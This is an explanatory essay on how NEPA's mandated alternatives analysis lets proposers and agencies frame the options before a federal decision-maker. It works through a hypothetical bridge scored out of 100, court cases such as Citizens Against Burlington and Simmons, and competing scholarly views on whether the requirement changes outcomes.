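# Mandated alternatives analysis in environmental review as a check on whoever frames the choice

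## How environmental review puts alternatives in front of a decision-maker

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The study must cover alternatives, meaning other ways to achieve the agency's goal and the option of not acting. NEPA also applies to projects that agencies pay for or permit, so it can cover a private mine or a town's road. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) puts the number of federal actions subject to NEPA at more than 100,000 a year.

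Before 1970, agencies had almost no duty to consider alternatives. The law professor Daniel Mandelker, in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2010), calls the alternatives requirement a major innovation and notes that ordinary land-use law has nothing like it. Someone who wants land rezoned for a bakery does not have to show whether a better site exists. In *Calvert Cliffs'* (1971), the first landmark NEPA case, a federal appeals court said the aim was to put "all possible approaches to a particular project" before each decision-maker, including total abandonment.

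### Why drafting the options is a form of power

Take a town with an old two-lane bridge that backs up every morning. The town wants a four-lane bridge on a new line through a riverside marsh, which would let the old bridge stay open during construction. Federal highway money would pay for most of it. The town and its state transportation department are the proposer, meaning whoever drafts the plan and the options around it. A federal highway official is the approver, who must decide on the plan. Suppose there are five things anyone could do about the bridge, and that the official, knowing all about each, would score them out of 100 like this:

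| Option | Official's score |
|---|---|
| Repair the old bridge, add buses, retime the traffic signals | 80 |
| Three-lane bridge on the old site | 70 |
| Four-lane bridge on the old site | 60 |
| Four-lane bridge through the marsh | 50 |
| Leave everything as it is | 30 |

The town shows the official two of the five options, the marsh bridge and leaving everything as it is. The marsh bridge scores 50 and leaving everything as it is scores 30, so the official approves the bridge. Nobody has lied, and the official has chosen the better of the two, but the best of the five would have scored 30 points higher.

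A proposer who shows two options can get any outcome except the approver's least favourite by pairing it with one the approver likes less. The town can get four of the five outcomes this way.

Suppose a rule requires one of the two options to be doing nothing, which means keeping the present bridge. The town can then get another option only if the official scores it above the present bridge. Because the official scores the present bridge at 30, the rule leaves the town no worse off. If the official found the present bridge tolerable and scored it at 65, the marsh bridge would lose to it.

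A rule that requires more options may not help. The official chooses the highest-scoring option on the list, so an extra option matters only if it beats the current best. The town could expand the list to four by adding a tunnel that scores 20 and a six-lane bridge that scores 10, and it would still get its marsh bridge.

The example assumes that the official cannot add options and knows nothing about the ones left out. A real official can reject both options and ask for something else. But it is hard to know what to ask for without drawings, traffic counts or costs for the missing options, and the proposer has the engineers who can produce them. An alternatives mandate is meant to make both assumptions less true. It requires the proposer to develop options it did not want, in public, where other people can point out what is missing.

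### What the statute asks for

As enacted, NEPA required a "detailed statement" on any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (Hart, 2022) lists the five subjects the statement had to cover: the action's effects, its unavoidable harm, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, any irreversible commitment of resources, and "alternatives to the proposed action".

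Those five words did not specify how many alternatives an agency had to consider, or how different and practical they had to be. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that NEPA created, addressed these questions in government-wide rules in 1978. The rules directed agencies to use the process to find and assess reasonable alternatives that would avoid or minimise environmental harm, and called the alternatives section the "heart" of the environmental impact statement. The Council withdrew all of its rules in April 2025 and left each agency to write its own procedures, so the wording of the statute now matters more.

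Congress had rewritten those words in 2023. The clause, in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, now calls for "a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposed agency action" that are "technically and economically feasible" and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". For "a no action alternative", the statement must also analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead.

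Agencies and courts had already been applying similar tests, so the rewrite changed practice less than its added length suggests. The purpose-and-need test is still odd in a check on the proposer, because the opening of the document defines the purpose and need, and any alternative that does not fit that definition is dropped. NEPA requires the agency to consider the remaining alternatives but allows it to reject the greener one.

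A separate paragraph of the U.S. Code requires agencies to "study, develop, and describe appropriate alternatives" wherever a proposal involves unresolved conflicts over the use of resources. This requirement applies even when an agency does not prepare a full environmental impact statement, and Mandelker cites it as the source of the duty to consider alternatives in shorter reviews.

The statute changed again on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed a permitting act (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarises the version senators introduced on 30 September. That version mostly changed terminology in the section containing the alternatives clause, replacing "proposal" with "proposed agency action". Its bigger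 changes to NEPA concerned which actions get reviewed and what a court can do about a bad review.

### Three levels of review

How much study an action gets depends on whether its environmental effects are likely to be significant.

Each agency keeps a list of the kinds of action that, in its experience, do not normally have significant effects. An action on the list gets a categorical exclusion, which ordinarily means no environmental study and no written comparison of alternatives. If the action is not on the list and its effects look minor or uncertain, the agency prepares an environmental assessment (EA), a shorter study that ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to do the full report. The full report, called a "detailed statement" in 1970, is now called an environmental impact statement (EIS). Agencies issue a draft for comment and then a final version.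 Since 2023 the statute has set page and time limits for both the EA and the EIS.

Most actions are categorically excluded from detailed review. The Congressional Research Service gives the historical shares as 95% or more for categorical exclusions, about 4% for environmental assessments (EAs) and 1% or less for environmental impact statements (EISs). These are rough estimates, and the EIS share may be well below 1%. Mandelker reported a belief in 2010 that EAs outnumbered EISs by a hundred to one, which would put the EIS share at about 0.04% if 4% of actions get an EA.

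Zapatka's *NEPA by the Numbers*, an August 2026 fact sheet from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, gives a firmer count for energy. It uses a dataset of 120,000 NEPA documents assembled by a federal laboratory. Of the energy-related actions in the dataset, 91% had a categorical exclusion. The true share may be higher, since not every agency publishes its exclusions. Larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get the heavier kinds of review, which is how the levels should work.

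So the full alternatives analysis applies to a small share of federal actions, though that share includes many of the largest projects. An agency can also avoid the full analysis by promising measures that reduce a project's effects, finding that the remaining effects are not significant, and stopping at an EA. Mandelker describes this "mitigated" finding as the strategy of choice for complying with NEPA, although the statute never mentions it. An EA still has to discuss alternatives, but the discussion is shorter and often covers little more than the proposal and doing nothing.

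The 2026 bill, as introduced, gave agencies more ways to do a lighter review. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, an agency could combine two or more exclusions to cover one action, or skip its own document where a state or tribal review served the same purpose. The bill also let a project's sponsor request an EIS instead of the shorter EA, which a sponsor might want if it expected a lawsuit.

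### The bridge, from proposal to lawsuit

If the marsh bridge cost $60 million and $45 million of that were federal, the federal money would bring the project under NEPA. The project would probably stay under NEPA with the new act. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, a Senate committee summary of the revised bill, projects with Department of Transportation funding remain covered unless the federal share is below $10 million. Filling a marsh is the sort of effect that calls for a full EIS.

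**Proposal.** The town starts shaping the options before any federal official has heard of the bridge. It picks a design and pays for engineering on it, so the marsh bridge is the only option with drawings when it reaches federal officials. The town also decides whether the approach roads on either bank belong to the same project. The proposer may also write the EIS. NEPA allows a state agency with statewide jurisdiction to do so for a project funded by federal grants to states, provided the responsible federal official gives guidance, takes part, and evaluates the result independently. Some states have gone further and taken over the federal government's review responsibilities for highways by agreement, which leaves less separation between proposer and approver. The Congressional Research Service counted seven such states in July 2025.

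**Purpose and need.** The agency next states what the project is for, and the wording limits which alternatives can qualify. Mandelker gives the example of a proposed bypass around a city. If the agency gives the purpose as "providing an additional highway route around the city", only highways will qualify. "Improving transportation in the city's metropolitan area" would also allow mass transit and better control of the turnings onto existing roads. Similarly, if the town writes that its project will "provide four lanes across the river", it rules out the repair-and-buses option (80) and the three-lane bridge (70) before anyone has studied them. Both stay in if it writes "reduce rush-hour delay at the crossing".

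**Scoping.** The agency then publishes a notice of its intent to prepare an EIS, and asks other agencies and the public which effects and alternatives it should study. Adding an option is easiest at this stage, because no one has yet spent a year analysing the others. A resident who rides the bus can propose more buses, though the town can answer that buses do not provide four lanes. The town also influences who attends by choosing where to hold the meeting and how plainly to describe the project.

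**Screening** cuts a long list of ideas to a short list for detailed study, using the statute's tests of feasibility and fit with the purpose and need. Two four-lane options remain, along with doing nothing. The four-lane bridge on the old site (60) would close the crossing for two years, and the town's consultants estimate the cost of the detours. If the cost is high enough, they can call the option economically infeasible, and the official may have no other estimate to compare with theirs. Ruling it out leaves only the marsh bridge and doing nothing, the same options the town would have chosen to present if no law had applied, but now with a written reason for each step.

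The draft environmental impact statement compares the effects of the remaining options and usually names the agency's preferred alternative. The proposer still has some influence over how the comparison presents the options. If a town proposes a bridge across a marsh, the bridge will look better in a comparison that leads with minutes of traffic delay than in one that leads with acres of marsh. If the town's traffic model assumes rapid growth, doing nothing will also look worse every year.

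**Comments.** At this stage, people outside the agency can challenge its choice of alternatives. The agency must consult federal bodies with legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them, and Hart notes that it must also put the draft out for public review and respond to comments. A wildlife agency might ask why the old site was dropped. A residents' group might hire its own engineer, who finds that the estimated cost of the detour is double what it should be. The agency must then respond in writing, either by restoring the option or by explaining why it will not. Judges can refuse to hear a point that nobody raised with the agency in time. The 2026 legislation appears to make that stricter. The ENR and EPW Democrats' summary describes a provision that ties the right to sue to having taken part in the comment period.

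**Final statement and record of decision.** The final EIS includes corrections and replies to comments. The official then issues a record of decision, which states what the agency chose and why. If the residents' engineer was persuasive, the official now compares the old-site bridge at 60 with the marsh bridge at 50, and the town loses. If the group had also got the purpose statement widened, the official would have the option at 80 to consider too. If nobody commented, or the replies held up, the official is back to comparing 50 with 30.

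Opponents can sue only once the agency's decision is final, not over a bad draft. NEPA has had no general provision for such lawsuits, so opponents have mostly used the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging what federal agencies do. The judge uses the agency's own file to decide whether it took a "hard look" at effects and alternatives and explained itself reasonably, but does not choose among the alternatives. The Congressional Research Service estimates that fewer than 1% of actions subject to NEPA are litigated. However, an agency cannot know in advance which reviews will end up in court, so the threat of a lawsuit can influence how it writes the others.

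When an agency lost, the ordinary remedy was vacatur, in which the court cancelled the decision and the project had no approval until the agency redid the work. David Bookbinder (2026) reports in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the bill, that the legislation would give a project's opponents 150 days to sue instead of the previous six years, and would have them file directly in a federal court of appeals. He does not think the shorter deadline matters much, because people who have followed a review usually know quickly whether they want to fight it.

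Bookbinder objects to the remedy. In a second memo on the revised text, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), he writes that courts could only send a flawed review back for repair, while the project's authorisation "shall remain in effect". If the signed act works that way, a court could agree that the official should have seen the old-site bridge, and the town could keep building in the marsh while the agency wrote the missing analysis.

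## Three views of what the requirement does

If construction goes on without the missing analysis, how much the bridge's opponents lose depends on what the official would have done with it. NEPA experts have disagreed about this since the early 1970s. Houck (2001), in *Is That All*, called NEPA both the most successful environmental law in the world and the most disappointing.

Defenders of the requirement believe the duty to show alternatives gives the approver a real check on the proposer. Some critics think agencies decide first and then write up alternatives they have no intention of choosing. Permitting reformers, who want projects approved faster, think Congress wrote a modest duty and judges turned it into a way to stop projects.

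### A real check

Defenders of the requirement trace their view to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, did not adopt full rules for complying with NEPA until December 1970. Under those rules, its staff wrote a statement on each plant's environmental effects and alternatives and sent it to a hearing board with the application. But the board did not have to consider the statement unless someone raised an environmental objection.

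Judge Skelly Wright wrote that this made "a mockery of the Act", reasoning that Congress could not have meant officials to pass folders along unopened. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an objector with enough information, energy and money would always turn up. The agency therefore had to weigh the environment itself at every important stage, and could not "sit back, like an umpire". The court also rejected a rule that delayed environmental review of some plants under construction until they were due for an operating licence, because by then the reactor would be finished and few alternatives would remain.

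Wright intended the written alternatives for people outside the process as well as the decision-maker, so that people such as the residents' engineer in the bridge example could weigh the factors for themselves.

The court said judges probably could not reverse an agency's decision unless it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. But agencies had to follow the procedures "to the fullest extent possible", and could not use delay or cost as an excuse.

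The Council on Environmental Quality called alternatives the "heart" of the statement in its 1978 rules, which fits this reading. An official can learn from a statement about the marsh bridge alone how many acres of marsh will be lost, but needs the other options to know whether that loss is necessary. Yost (2019), who led the drafting of the rules, writes that the courts came to require a full range of alternatives as well as adequate science.

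None of this explains why an agency that wants to build would heed its own analysis. Serge Taylor offered an explanation in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes how the process starts. An agency that builds dams employs mostly civil engineers. If it has to report on fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish.

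Taylor argued that these inside analysts cannot do much alone, because their managers can overrule them. They gain influence from critics outside the agency: environmental groups, other agencies and, behind them, the courts. An analyst who thinks an option deserves study can warn a manager that outsiders will attack the statement if it leaves that option out. The outsiders rely on the analysts for information they could not easily collect themselves.

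McElfish (2009), in *NEPA and Liberty, Now and Forever*, describes the same thing from an environmental lawyer's perspective. He writes that the prospect of a lawsuit can help officials persuade their superiors to look more seriously at "a superficially less attractive alternative." He thinks most of the accountability happens inside the agency, which would explain how about 100 court cases a year could influence the 50,000 to 70,000 reviews he counted.

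If Taylor and McElfish are right, much of the effect will be hard to see. When an analyst talks a manager out of a bad project, no one writes an impact statement about it. Legal Planet includes in this effect the changes agencies make to avoid a full EIS, and warns that agencies may also drop useful work to avoid one, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk.

An analyst's influence may also depend on where the agency places her. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 16 people experienced in environmental assessment and 16 in cost-benefit analysis, and found that analysts' place in the organisation affected how they did the analysis.

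Defenders also point to cases in which the process visibly changed something. McElfish represented a town that was worried about a new railway line to a power plant. During scoping, an apple farmer suggested a route that neither the government nor the power company's consultants had thought of, and the builders used it. In another case, a retired test pilot checked the tables in a 1,500-page draft EIS on introducing non-native oysters to Chesapeake Bay and found mathematical errors that understated the risk of some alternatives by several orders of magnitude.

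Sometimes the analysis leads an agency to do nothing. The Clinton White House's *NEPA and the Integration of Economic, Environmental, and Social Goals* describes a plan to expand the customs docks at a bridge on the Mexican border. The government's property agency studied six designs, costing from $27 million to $54 million, and the option of not building. Time-and-motion studies for the environmental impact statement showed that the queues came from having too few inspectors, not too few docks, so the agency chose not to build.

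The Council on Environmental Quality called NEPA a success in *A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997). The Council surveyed and met people who had worked with the law, including federal agencies, states, businesses, academics and campaign groups, and it deliberately included critics. The study therefore records what experienced people thought of NEPA, but it did not measure how often decisions changed.

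One of its witnesses, James Watkins, was an approver. As Secretary of Energy, he had put off choosing a technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. He told Congress in 1992 "thank God for NEPA", because there had been so much pressure to make a choice that would have been wrong for the country.

### A paper exercise

Some of the best evidence for the critics is in the same 1997 review. Participants reported that agencies and companies usually begin planning long before the NEPA process starts, and that by then "alternatives and strategic choices are foreclosed". Many of the agencies' NEPA staff said that colleagues still treated the EIS as a compliance requirement. The Council concluded that millions of dollars, years of time and tons of paper had gone into documents with little effect on decisions.

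Joseph Sax, one of the founders of American environmental law, was making this complaint as early as 1973, when NEPA was three years old. "The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA" attacked the premise that an agency will behave better if it has to disclose what it is doing, and called faith in procedural reform "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". Sax knew of no solid evidence that making officials write findings and reasons improved their decisions.

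Sax's reasons were about incentives. He warned reformers not to expect hired experts to undermine their employers, or agencies to abandon their traditional friends. He also thought agencies learn what a legislature wants from what it funds, whatever policy it has declared. On this view, an agency that Congress funds to build dams will build them, and will use its environmental statements to justify each dam as the best choice.

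Sax would therefore expect the fisheries scientist to write what her employer needs, but Taylor thought she would argue for protecting the fish if critics outside the agency made it risky for her manager to ignore her.

Other early critics focused on timing. Gray (1979), in *NEPA*, quotes complaints that agencies often prepared statements after making the basic decisions. He also quotes John Dingell, who had led the bill in the House of Representatives, on the breeding of "impact writers". A statement can be written after the decision without anyone lying. The town's consultants could write 400 accurate pages comparing the marsh bridge with the one on the old site. But if the town had already settled on the marsh when it paid for the drawings, the comparison would serve to support an application.

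Richard Andrews's *NEPA in Practice*, another early assessment, found that agencies had given almost all their attention to producing statements and had mostly neglected the national environmental policy that the law also declares. Andrews judged NEPA very effective as administrative reform but much less effective as environmental policy.

Some critics want to keep the analysis and add duties that constrain the decision itself. The Supreme Court has held that NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The federal official could therefore read that repairing the old bridge and adding buses scores 80 and the marsh bridge scores 50, and still approve the marsh bridge. Ronald Janis's *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, written soon after Sax's attack, argued that courts should also review the substance of the decision. Kalen (2020), a law professor, wants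 to require agencies to balance environmental harm against a project's benefits.

A Connecticut road shows what a binding rule can add. The state's transportation department began work on a new 12-mile expressway in 1973 and spent 12 years preparing an EIS. In 1987 it applied for a permit to fill 77 acres of wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers refused two years later, partly because widening the existing highway was practicable and would do less harm to wetlands. The Council on Environmental Quality cited the case in 1997 to show why agencies should coordinate earlier. For critics who want binding duties, the case matters because the state still preferred its expressway after the EIS, and the refusal came under a separate wetlands law.

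### A costly obstacle

Permitting reformers begin by pointing out how little Congress expected environmental review to involve. According to Bennon and Wilson's *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), nobody mentioned court review of environmental studies in the debates on the bill. Of the 423 environmental impact statements that state highway departments drafted between June and August 1971, most had fewer than 15 pages and only six had more than 85. The final statement for an 88-mile Utah railway in 2021 had 3,600 pages.

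Schiff and Yates (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, blame the courts for most of the change. Both are attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation. They trace part of the trouble to a late compromise in the Senate. Senator Henry Jackson's draft would have required the responsible official to make a "finding" that the agency had studied the environmental effects. Senator Edmund Muskie did not trust single-mission agencies to do this properly, so he had the "finding" changed to a "detailed statement", on which other agencies would comment. Schiff and Yates think this turned an internal exercise into a public one and made it easier for judges to be demanding, because they could say they were enforcing procedure.

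Schiff and Yates begin their account of the courts with *Calvert Cliffs*. The Supreme Court later took a much narrower view of the judge's role, and it has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. But lower courts kept adding detailed requirements over thousands of cases. They felt able to cancel approvals that broke these requirements because, in theory, they were not telling the agency what to decide. Schiff and Yates argue that this made a procedural law more powerful than it looked, because one gap in the study could send a project back to the start even though the agency was free to choose whatever it liked.

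By a "veto by delay", reformers mean that opponents can stop a project by delaying it until the money runs out, without persuading anyone that it is bad. In the bridge example, the town's construction price may expire next year, or its council may lose interest after an election. A group that dislikes the marsh bridge because of the traffic noise could sue over a badly explained alternative and win another two years of study, and the alternative might never be built.

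The threat can also change reviews that nobody challenges. Suppose that losing in court would cost the town $12 million in delay and rework, and that its lawyers put the chance of losing at 20%, for an expected loss of $2.4 million. If $1 million of extra studies would cut the chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to $600,000, and the town is $800,000 better off for ordering them, even if no official reads them. Schiff and Yates call the general pattern "defensive NEPA", in which agencies try to cover every imaginable issue in detail.

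The Regulatory Transparency Project's *National Environmental Policy Act* goes further than Schiff and Yates, calling NEPA the most costly, burdensome and ineffective environmental law in American history. It estimates that direct federal spending on compliance is perhaps $1 billion a year or more, but says no one knows the exact amount.

Some reformers have environmental reasons of their own, since cutting carbon emissions means building a lot of power plants and transmission lines, which also need permits. Bennon and Wilson studied large projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018 and found that nearly two-thirds of the solar projects faced lawsuits. A 2022 article from the Environmental Law Institute criticizes the delay of a nuclear reactor in Georgia that entered federal permitting in 2006 and was still not open.

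Schiff and Yates expect agencies to go on studying effects, asking for comments and taking public responsibility for their plans, and they accept that NEPA litigation helped make the environment a normal consideration in government decisions. They object to judges stopping a project because its paperwork was "suboptimal". The Supreme Court largely agreed with them in *Seven County* (2025). Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, fears that the Court's reasoning could lead to a wider unravelling of environmental law. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA*, finds it remarkable that reformers still make weakening NEPA a top priority after its dramatic losses over the past three years.

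### Where they disagree

Critics complain that NEPA produces useless paperwork and that it delays projects. These complaints are compatible, and Mallett, in *Backdoor NEPA Proceduralization*, suggests that both are arguably right. Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, traces them to the same cause. Predictions of a project's effects are always inexact, so someone can always contest them, and agencies protect themselves by writing long documents from which readers learn little.

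The threat of a lawsuit is harder to agree about, because all sides give it a different job. In Taylor's account it makes managers listen to their own analysts. Reformers think it makes them pad the file. A follower of Sax would expect it to change what an agency writes and leave what it wants to build as it was. All three could be true of different agencies, or of the same agency on different projects. If so, weakening the threat would save money and also cost the fisheries scientist some of her influence, and the balance between them would depend on the answers to more specific questions:

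1. **Who defines the problem?** The four-lane purpose statement cost the official the two best options. But the town is paying for part of the bridge, and there is something to be said for letting it decide what it is trying to buy.

2. **What is the baseline?** Not building won at the Mexican border because someone checked what was causing the queues. In the bridge example, the traffic forecast comes from the town.

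3. **Was the choice still open?** Both the 1997 review and Gray's critics describe analysis that began too late. Defenders can answer that agencies should start earlier, but a proposer has to do some planning before there is anything to analyse.

4. **How large is the project?** If the approach roads are a separate project, no one has to compare the marsh bridge with a different road network. Reformers worry about the opposite mistake, in which a railway's review has to cover oil wells and refineries that the railway regulator does not control.

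5. **Who must find the missing option?** *Calvert Cliffs* put the primary responsibility on the agency. In McElfish's case the useful idea came from an apple farmer, and it is not obvious what would have happened if he had missed the meeting.

6. **What do courts enforce?** The dispute is about how bad an omission must be before a judge should act, and whether construction should stop when one does.

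7. **Do outcomes change?** Sax said he had seen no solid evidence that they do. Taylor's theory predicts changes that happen early and leave little trace, which makes it difficult to test by counting the options in finished statements.

8. **What does it cost, and who pays?** Reformers count the studies, the delays and the projects that never get built. *Price of Speed*, a recent comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, argues that weakening NEPA moves the costs of development around without reducing them. If the marsh used to hold back floodwater, for example, a cheaper review for the town could mean a wet basement for someone downstream.

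## Who defines the problem the alternatives must solve

An agency does not have to study an option in detail if the option fails to meet the project's stated purpose and need. For example, when the federal highway agency planned a replacement for the Woodrow Wilson Bridge outside Washington, it dropped the designs with only ten lanes. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* defended this decision, arguing that ten lanes would not do enough to relieve congestion and improve safety, which was the project's purpose. The agency did not have to determine whether a ten-lane bridge would have been better for the historic district beside it.

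Each condition in a purpose statement can remove more options. In the marsh-bridge example, building on the old site would close the crossing for two years, so the town needs only one extra phrase to get rid of that design:

| Purpose as the town writes it | Options left, besides doing nothing | Best score available |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce rush-hour delay at the crossing | All four | 80 |
| Provide four lanes across the river | Old-site and marsh four-lane bridges | 60 |
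| Provide four lanes across the river without closing the crossing | Marsh bridge | 50 |

The third wording rules out the old-site bridge before anyone considers money, so the town no longer needs its consultants' estimate of what the detours would cost.

Judges follow the same order, asking first whether the purpose statement was reasonable and then whether the agency considered enough alternatives for that purpose. An opponent who wants a missing option studied may therefore have to challenge the purpose statement first. The hardest cases are those where a company or city wants to build something and the federal agency only decides whether to approve it, because the applicant and the agency may have different purposes.

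### The Toledo cargo hub

In the late 1980s Burlington Air Express, a freight airline, was flying from a Second World War hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It looked at 17 sites in four states and chose the airport at Toledo, Ohio. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that state and local governments had lured the airline by agreeing to build a $30 million sorting facility and make $28 million in other improvements. Toledo had recently lost more than 50 major companies and 7,000 jobs, and its port authority expected the hub to bring in about 1,000. Residents near the airport expected 44 takeoffs and landings a night.

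The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the expansion. Its EIS listed five options:

1. approve the port authority's plan;
2. approve a different layout at the same airport;
3. route the planes there differently;
4. do nothing;
5. approve plans for other airports, including the one in Fort Wayne.

The FAA studied only the first and the fourth in depth, and approved the plan in July 1990. A group of residents sued.

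The challengers lost in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991). Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, future Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas held that "the goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives." He gave the example of a proposed nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. If its purpose is to supply New England with energy, a reactor in northern New York might do equally well. If it is also meant to create jobs in Vernon, the New York reactor would be much less useful.

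Thomas held that the agency sets a project's goals and that courts should accept any reasonable choice. The agency should consider the applicant's needs and, perhaps more importantly, the views of Congress. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had left airlines free to decide which cities to serve. The FAA could therefore aim to launch a hub in Toledo and help the city's economy. A hub in Fort Wayne would do nothing for Toledo, so the FAA could leave it out of the alternatives it studied.

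The residents had relied on *Van Abbema v. Fornell*, a 1986 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The decision said that agencies must look for other ways to achieve the "general goal" of a project, which the residents took to be a permanent hub for Burlington. Thomas replied that NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives to the federal action, which are different from alternatives to the applicant's proposal. He also saw no principled way to tell a general goal from a specific one, and he thought the residents' approach would leave judges to define a project's purpose.

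In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one option could meet them and the environmental impact statement (EIS) becomes "a foreordained formality". He upheld the EIS for the Toledo airport expansion even though only one option met the goal. The ruling is consistent because the limit applies only to unreasonable narrowness. But the limit gives opponents little help when the applicant has a respectable reason for wanting exactly what it proposed.

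The ruling also relied on a goal that the FAA had never stated. Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, found that the FAA's statement described its duty to review the airport's design and to help establish air cargo hubs, and mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the project. The court itself made Toledo's economy a goal, although Thomas had said that defining goals was not a judge's job. This mattered because a hub in Fort Wayne would also have been an air cargo hub, but would not have served the goal the court added.

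Judge James Buckley dissented on this part of the case. He accepted that Toledo might be the only suitable site, but thought the FAA could not know because it had not checked. Burlington's consultants had written a confidential report on the 17 sites, and the FAA neither summarised it in the EIS nor said there whether it had seen it. The consultants told the FAA that they recommended Toledo as a matter of business judgement, which is a weaker claim than that no other site would work. Burlington admitted that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, where money had been a main obstacle.

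In April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority, still trying to attract Burlington, told the company that it could probably put together a financial package like Toledo's. Burlington replied warmly that it would look to Fort Wayne if anything went wrong with the Toledo plan. In June Burlington's chief executive wrote "for the record" that the company had no existing viable alternative, and the FAA did not pursue the matter further.

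Buckley also objected that the FAA had counted Toledo's new jobs as a benefit that would be lost if nothing was done, without subtracting the jobs Fort Wayne would lose. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so most of Toledo's initial gain was a transfer from Fort Wayne.

The port authority had even chosen the consulting firm that wrote most of the EIS. Thomas held that this broke the rules because the FAA was required to make that choice. He ordered the firm to disclose any financial interest in the outcome but let the EIS stand.

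### One lake for two users

In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to dam Sugar Creek. The new lake would supply the city and a neighbouring rural water district, which had 15,000 customers. It would also flood about 1.5 square miles of wetlands, woods and farmland. The Corps considered only options that would supply both users from a single source.

The case reached the Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Van Abbema*. Cudahy (1997), in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, wrote that an agency can evade NEPA by contriving "a purpose so slender" that it excludes the competing alternatives. He thought the Corps had done this, though he presumed it was inadvertent. Marion and the water district both needed water, but they did not necessarily need it from the same source. The plaintiffs had pointed to a pipeline from an existing lake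 that ran seven miles from Marion's treatment plant, while Sugar Creek was twelve miles away.

The Corps answered that Marion was the applicant and wanted one reservoir. Cudahy rejected this, openly disagreed with the *Burlington* majority, and quoted Buckley on the need for scepticism about "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary". He accepted that a single source might be the best answer, and probably was, but said the Corps had never tested that assumption. The record contained a claim that two projects would cost more than one, but no figures.

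A judge had told the Corps much the same thing earlier in the litigation, but the Corps then wrote a full EIS with the same gap. By 1997 the permit had been in dispute for years, and Marion had been searching for water for eight years. Cudahy regretted the delay but cancelled the permit.

His approach would probably have brought Fort Wayne into the Toledo study. But *Simmons* is the easier case. A single reservoir was a means to Marion's end, which a pipeline would also have met, and an agency can test a claim about means without changing the applicant's goal. Toledo's port authority would have gained nothing from a hub in Indiana, because the location was part of its goal.

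Kirsch and Rippy had proposed a similar separation in 1991. They wanted agencies to state the *need* first, as an objective account of what is lacking, and use it to decide which alternatives to study. The *purpose* could then explain why the agency preferred one of them. If a region is short of electricity, the need is more electricity, even if the agency's purpose is to license a reactor. If the agency combines the two and writes "provide electricity and encourage the nuclear industry", only reactors will qualify.

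This would have worked well in Marion, where the need was water. Its effect in Toledo is less clear, because Burlington needed a hub and the city needed jobs. An agency that started from jobs would have had to consider alternatives that have nothing to do with airports. Thomas's point was that someone would still have to choose between the two needs.

### A company's goals in a federal statement

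Kaiser, a company that had mined iron in the California desert until 1983, wanted to turn the mine into the largest landfill in the United States. The landfill, about a mile and a half from Joshua Tree National Park, would have taken up to 20,000 tons of rubbish a day. Kaiser needed surrounding land that belonged to the federal Bureau of Land Management, so it offered other desert land in exchange.

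The Bureau's EIS gave four purposes: to meet southern California's long-term demand for landfill space, provide a long-term income from a landfill, find a use for the leftover rock at the mine, and plan the future of the old miners' town. In the Ninth Circuit's *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management*, decided in 2009 and amended in 2010, Judge Harry Pregerson accepted the first as a proper aim for the Bureau. The other three were aims of Kaiser, which would receive the income, own the rock and benefit from the town.

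Kaiser's private goals narrowed the list of alternatives. The Bureau had considered sending less waste to landfill and putting the landfill somewhere else. The court thought both could help meet the demand for landfill space, but the Bureau studied neither in detail because neither would meet Kaiser's objectives. Of the six options it studied, all except taking no action involved some kind of landfill.

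The Ninth Circuit did not require agencies to ignore what an applicant wants. It quoted *Burlington* with approval and said that considering private objectives is "a far cry" from letting them define the project. It also distinguished an earlier case in which it had accepted an applicant-centred purpose for a timber facility in Alaska. The Corps of Engineers had handled that permit under rules that gave weight to the applicant's purpose, whereas the Bureau told staff in its handbook to describe the Bureau's purpose and not the applicant's.

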